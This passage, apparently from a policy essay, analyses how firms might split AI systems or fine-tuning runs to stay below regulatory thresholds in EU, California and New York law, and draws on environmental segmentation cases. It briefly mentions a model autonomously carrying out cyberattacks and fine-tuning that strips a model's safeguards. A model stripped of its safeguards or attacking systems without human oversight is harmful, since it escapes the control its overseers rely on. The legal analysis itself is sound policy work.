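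A company could also divide its product by task. Under the draft guidance, a tool that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen could be exempt, while one that decides which qualifications to require would be high-risk. A tool that only refers a recruiter to relevant data may also be exempt as preparation for a human decision. A company might therefore replace one candidate-ranking tool with several tools, each presented as preparatory, that together leave the recruiter little to decide. Providers must register exempt systems in a database, so a regulator could at least notice if one company registered several tools that fit together.

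A company that makes a *substantial modification* to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that a company might change the prompts instead of retraining the model, then argue that the change was too small to count. That argument looks weak because the definition quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) depends on whether a change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Turning a scheduling assistant into a tool for ranking employees would change its purpose even if the engineers edited only the prompt. However, the definition excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment, so a provider might try to write a plan broad enough to cover almost any later change.

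### One third at a time

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a separate rule applies only to companies that modify another developer's general-purpose model. Under this rule, the Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute that trained the original.

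Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a downstream company modifies it three times in one year, using 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time.

| Modification | Share of the original's compute | Share of the compute behind the previous version | Running total as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 19% | 90% |

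If the Commission adds the modifications together, the second modification takes the company past one third. After the third modification, the model has received 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and is above the threshold for the extra duties. But if each modification counts separately, the company never reaches one third, so it is not the provider of the modified model. Neither company then has to notify the Commission, because the original developer's own model is below the threshold.

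The section of the guidelines with the one-third rule refers to "the modification" and gives no instruction to add successive modifications together. There is still a good case for adding them, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the model has changed significantly, and three modifications can change a model as much as one large one. Under the guidelines' general rule for estimating cumulative training compute, developers should also count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

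A company that splits its fine-tuning into several modifications, each below the threshold, could argue that it relied on the European Commission's wording. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically when the modification or fine-tuning uses more than one-third" of the original compute, and that most modifications will fall below this high threshold. The case for counting the modifications' compute together is stronger if one company planned them together, but the Commission should write this into the guidelines so that companies don't have to guess.

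The case for adding modifications together is weaker if three unrelated companies make one each. The third company would become responsible for decisions the first two made, and the original developer may not have foreseen the result either. But if each modification is counted separately, a model could receive 90% more compute without anyone becoming its new provider, even if nobody was trying to avoid the rule.

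The Commission does stop companies from gaining an advantage by not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model. If a downstream company can't find out or estimate that figure, it has to use one third of a fixed threshold instead. For the model in the example, the limit would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, one sixtieth of the 2 × 10²⁴ that would apply if the company knew the figure.

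An earlier version of the rule would have made splitting much harder. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, which appears to describe the consultation draft, gives a limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for any general-purpose model. Each modification in the example uses 600 times that much compute. But the lower limit would also have covered many more small companies.

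Even if the Commission added modifications together, it would still miss the small but dangerous changes that worry Sun and colleagues, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. To catch them, a regulator would have to apply the broader test of whether the model's capabilities or risks had changed significantly.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law explicitly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds three rounds of reinforcement learning of 10²⁵ each, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

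The rule is less clear when one company trains a model and another continues training it. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" partly by how much compute the developer has used or intends to use. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The result may be a frontier model, but the company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it used only 2 × 10²⁵ operations itself.

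SB 53 also has a rule against splitting a company to avoid its strictest duties. These duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their *affiliates*, is above $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner. Moving training to a small subsidiary would therefore not avoid the duties, although moving it to an independent partner might.

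The law also sets a threshold for harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The incident must be one of the kinds the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

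Suppose a model carries out 500 unconnected cyberattacks that each cause $3 million in damage. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single attack comes close to the threshold. If the model instead attacks one software supplier and causes the same damage to its 500 customers, the attack could easily count as a single incident. The law does not define where one incident ends and another begins. A developer could therefore call the 500 attacks separate even if the attackers had all used the same flaw in its filters.

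The wording is reasonable in that lawmakers wanted to address sudden disasters, and a popular product might contribute to $1 billion in small losses over many years, as email probably has. They could keep that purpose and still make splitting harder by treating harms as one incident when they have the same cause and occur close together in time. The 500 attacks would then count together if they depended on one flaw, but unrelated frauds would still count separately.

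The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million in compute. The law would therefore have covered a model distilled for $8 million in compute, even if the company sold only that model and kept the expensive original private. Two specialised models distilled for $4 million each might have fallen outside the distillation clause, because it did not add their costs together.

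The June version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a developer could not reset the count by starting a new model. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closer to California's law, so the distillation clause is most useful here as an example of how to draft such a rule.

### Disputes over separate parts

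The three disputes that Sun and colleagues examine show how much can depend on whether a court or regulator looks at one part or the whole. None of them was about a compute threshold, and none shows a company dividing a product to get below one.

Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from images it collected from public websites. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion of them. Clearview argued that its algorithm was separate from the database of *faceprints*, the numerical descriptions of faces that the algorithm compares. Its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar distinction. The company could not give most private customers access to the database, but it could still sell the algorithm separately.

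Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia instead treated the faceprints as biometric data about identifiable people and objected to the whole process, from collecting the images to matching them. Sun and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is not proof that separating the parts was enough to protect Clearview. The settlement, in which the company admitted no liability, was also not a court's judgment that the parts were separate.

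The two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, tried to shift responsibility from their system to the model inside it. The app used another company's language model and regularly produced sexually explicit conversations for paying subscribers. The developers argued that the model already had this ability and that they had only made it available. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted both of producing obscene materials for profit, citing their own work on the system, including changes to its standing instructions and safety settings. They later appealed.

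The court's reasoning is convincing because the developers' choices could explain why the explicit material appeared so regularly. If the developers had passed on the model's answers unchanged, their responsibility would have been much harder to separate from the model provider's.

Italy's action against ChatGPT had the opposite problem, because the remedy applied to the product while part of the complaint was about the model. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted the service, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. It allowed ChatGPT to return after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. These changes improved the service, but a model can still retain traces of its training data after such changes, and OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed the personal data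 from earlier training.

One company ran both the model and the service in Italy, so the authority at least knew whom to order. If one company had supplied the model and another the chatbot, the chatbot's operator could have changed the notices but not retrained the model. The model's supplier might have argued that the order did not apply to it.

### How environmental law treats split projects

Governments dealt with project splitting long before they regulated AI. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of major projects in detail before approving them. An agency that wanted to avoid a long study of a 60-mile highway could divide it into six sections and find that none had a significant effect. Lawyers call this *segmentation*, and courts have repeatedly ruled against it.

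A common test is whether each part has *independent utility*, meaning that it would be worth building without the others. A bypass around a town can pass this test. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had approved a logging road without studying the timber sales that the road would make possible. A federal appeals court held that the agency had to study the road and the sales together, because neither would have gone ahead without the other.

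*Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014) concerned a gas company that upgraded one pipeline through four separate projects. The court held that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission should have assessed them together, because they overlapped in time and were physically, functionally and financially connected. The court did not need to find that the company had divided the work in bad faith.

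US rules against splitting projects are weaker today. For decades, federal regulations required agencies to assess connected actions together. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations, leaving agencies to rely on the statute, court decisions and their own procedures. The same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a Utah railway did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The judgment was about the effects of separate projects and did not abolish the independent utility test. But the Court also instructed judges to give agencies substantial deference, which probably makes it harder to challenge an agency's decision about where a project ends.

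The European Union has a firmer rule. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice considered Irish size limits below which projects such as peat extraction needed no environmental assessment. Many small projects had together destroyed valuable bog, although none was large enough to require an assessment. The court held that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the law, and that Ireland should have considered the cumulative effect of the projects. In 2008 it applied the same principle to Madrid's ring road, which the city had divided into separate projects.

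The American and European tests can give different results for AI. If each of the three 30% modifications produced a version that customers wanted, each had independent utility, and an assessor might treat them separately under the American test. Under the European test, the assessor would still consider their combined effect. A private teacher model whose only purpose is to produce a smaller one has no independent utility, so an assessor should count the two models together under either test.

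The independent utility test helps identify artificial divisions but works poorly for gradual change. A company can also try to pass it by finding a minor use for every part. Clearview's algorithm has a real use without its database, since another organisation could run it on its own photographs. Showing that the algorithm is separable would therefore not settle whether the combined service was acceptable.

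### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add related parts together. A regulator could count all modifications that a company and its affiliates make to the same original model within two years, along with any private teacher model that exists mainly to produce the product. The downstream company in the earlier example would then become a provider at its second modification.

This would also affect companies that are not trying to stay below the threshold. A small firm that adapts a model for four languages, using 10% of the original compute each time, would reach a total of 40%. A rule that counted everyone's compute would be much worse. A university team that uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP adds only about 0.003%, and should not owe the same duties as the company that trained the original. A regulator could count all the compute when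 judging how capable the model is, but only the compute under one organization's control when deciding who has the duties.

Original developers could help count the compute used for fine-tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring them to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute and to check the identity of customers who want to modify a model. A developer that hosts the model could keep a running total for each customer, but this would be impossible for weights that anyone can download. Identity checks might also exclude small customers who are expensive to verify.

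A company could also be required to fix the unit of analysis before anyone runs a test. Ziosi and colleagues say an organisation should define the system's boundaries at the planning stage, and Sun and colleagues recommend that model providers document exactly where they think their model ends. A company would then find it harder to call a component separate after someone complained about it, but it could still choose a convenient boundary at the start. Small developers often change their products every few weeks, so a rigid boundary would soon be out of date. They could be allowed to move it if they explained why and published one set of results for both the old and the new boundary.

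Requiring companies to report results for the whole system as well as its parts would reveal some splits that a fixed boundary misses, since ten risks that are each under 1% can add up to much more. For the product with six specialist models, the company would report each model's compute and test the whole product as customers use it. The total compute should trigger that test but not decide its outcome, because six modest models may be far less capable than one large model. Testing a whole product is expensive, and a small company that buys its models from others may not know how they were trained. A regulator could limit the requirement to large companies or accept information directly from the models' suppliers.

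Someone outside the company could decide how to divide a system for assessment. The EU already allows this to some extent, because the Commission can designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A regulator could go further by letting the company propose a list of parts and then merging any that seemed to belong together. Companies would have less reason to split a product if they knew the regulator could merge the parts.

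Outsiders have their own incentives. A cautious regulator might assess all the parts as one system, while a private assessor might accept any division its client proposed. Merging parts late in development could also delay a release by months, which is usually harder on a small company than a large one. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its test in advance and merging parts only when the combined product performs about as well as the most advanced models.

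All of these remedies leave a sharp jump in duties at the threshold, and so would raising it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would spare more small developers, but a company just above it would have as much reason to split its model as one just above 10²⁵ has today.

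Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to split a system by making duties rise gradually with compute. If compliance cost $20,000 per unit of compute, the 240-unit project from the start of this section would owe $4.8 million whether the company kept it whole or divided it into three. However, even a developer with a single unit would owe something. Exempting the smallest developers would solve that problem but create a new threshold. Companies would save little by splitting to stay below it if the duties just above it were light.
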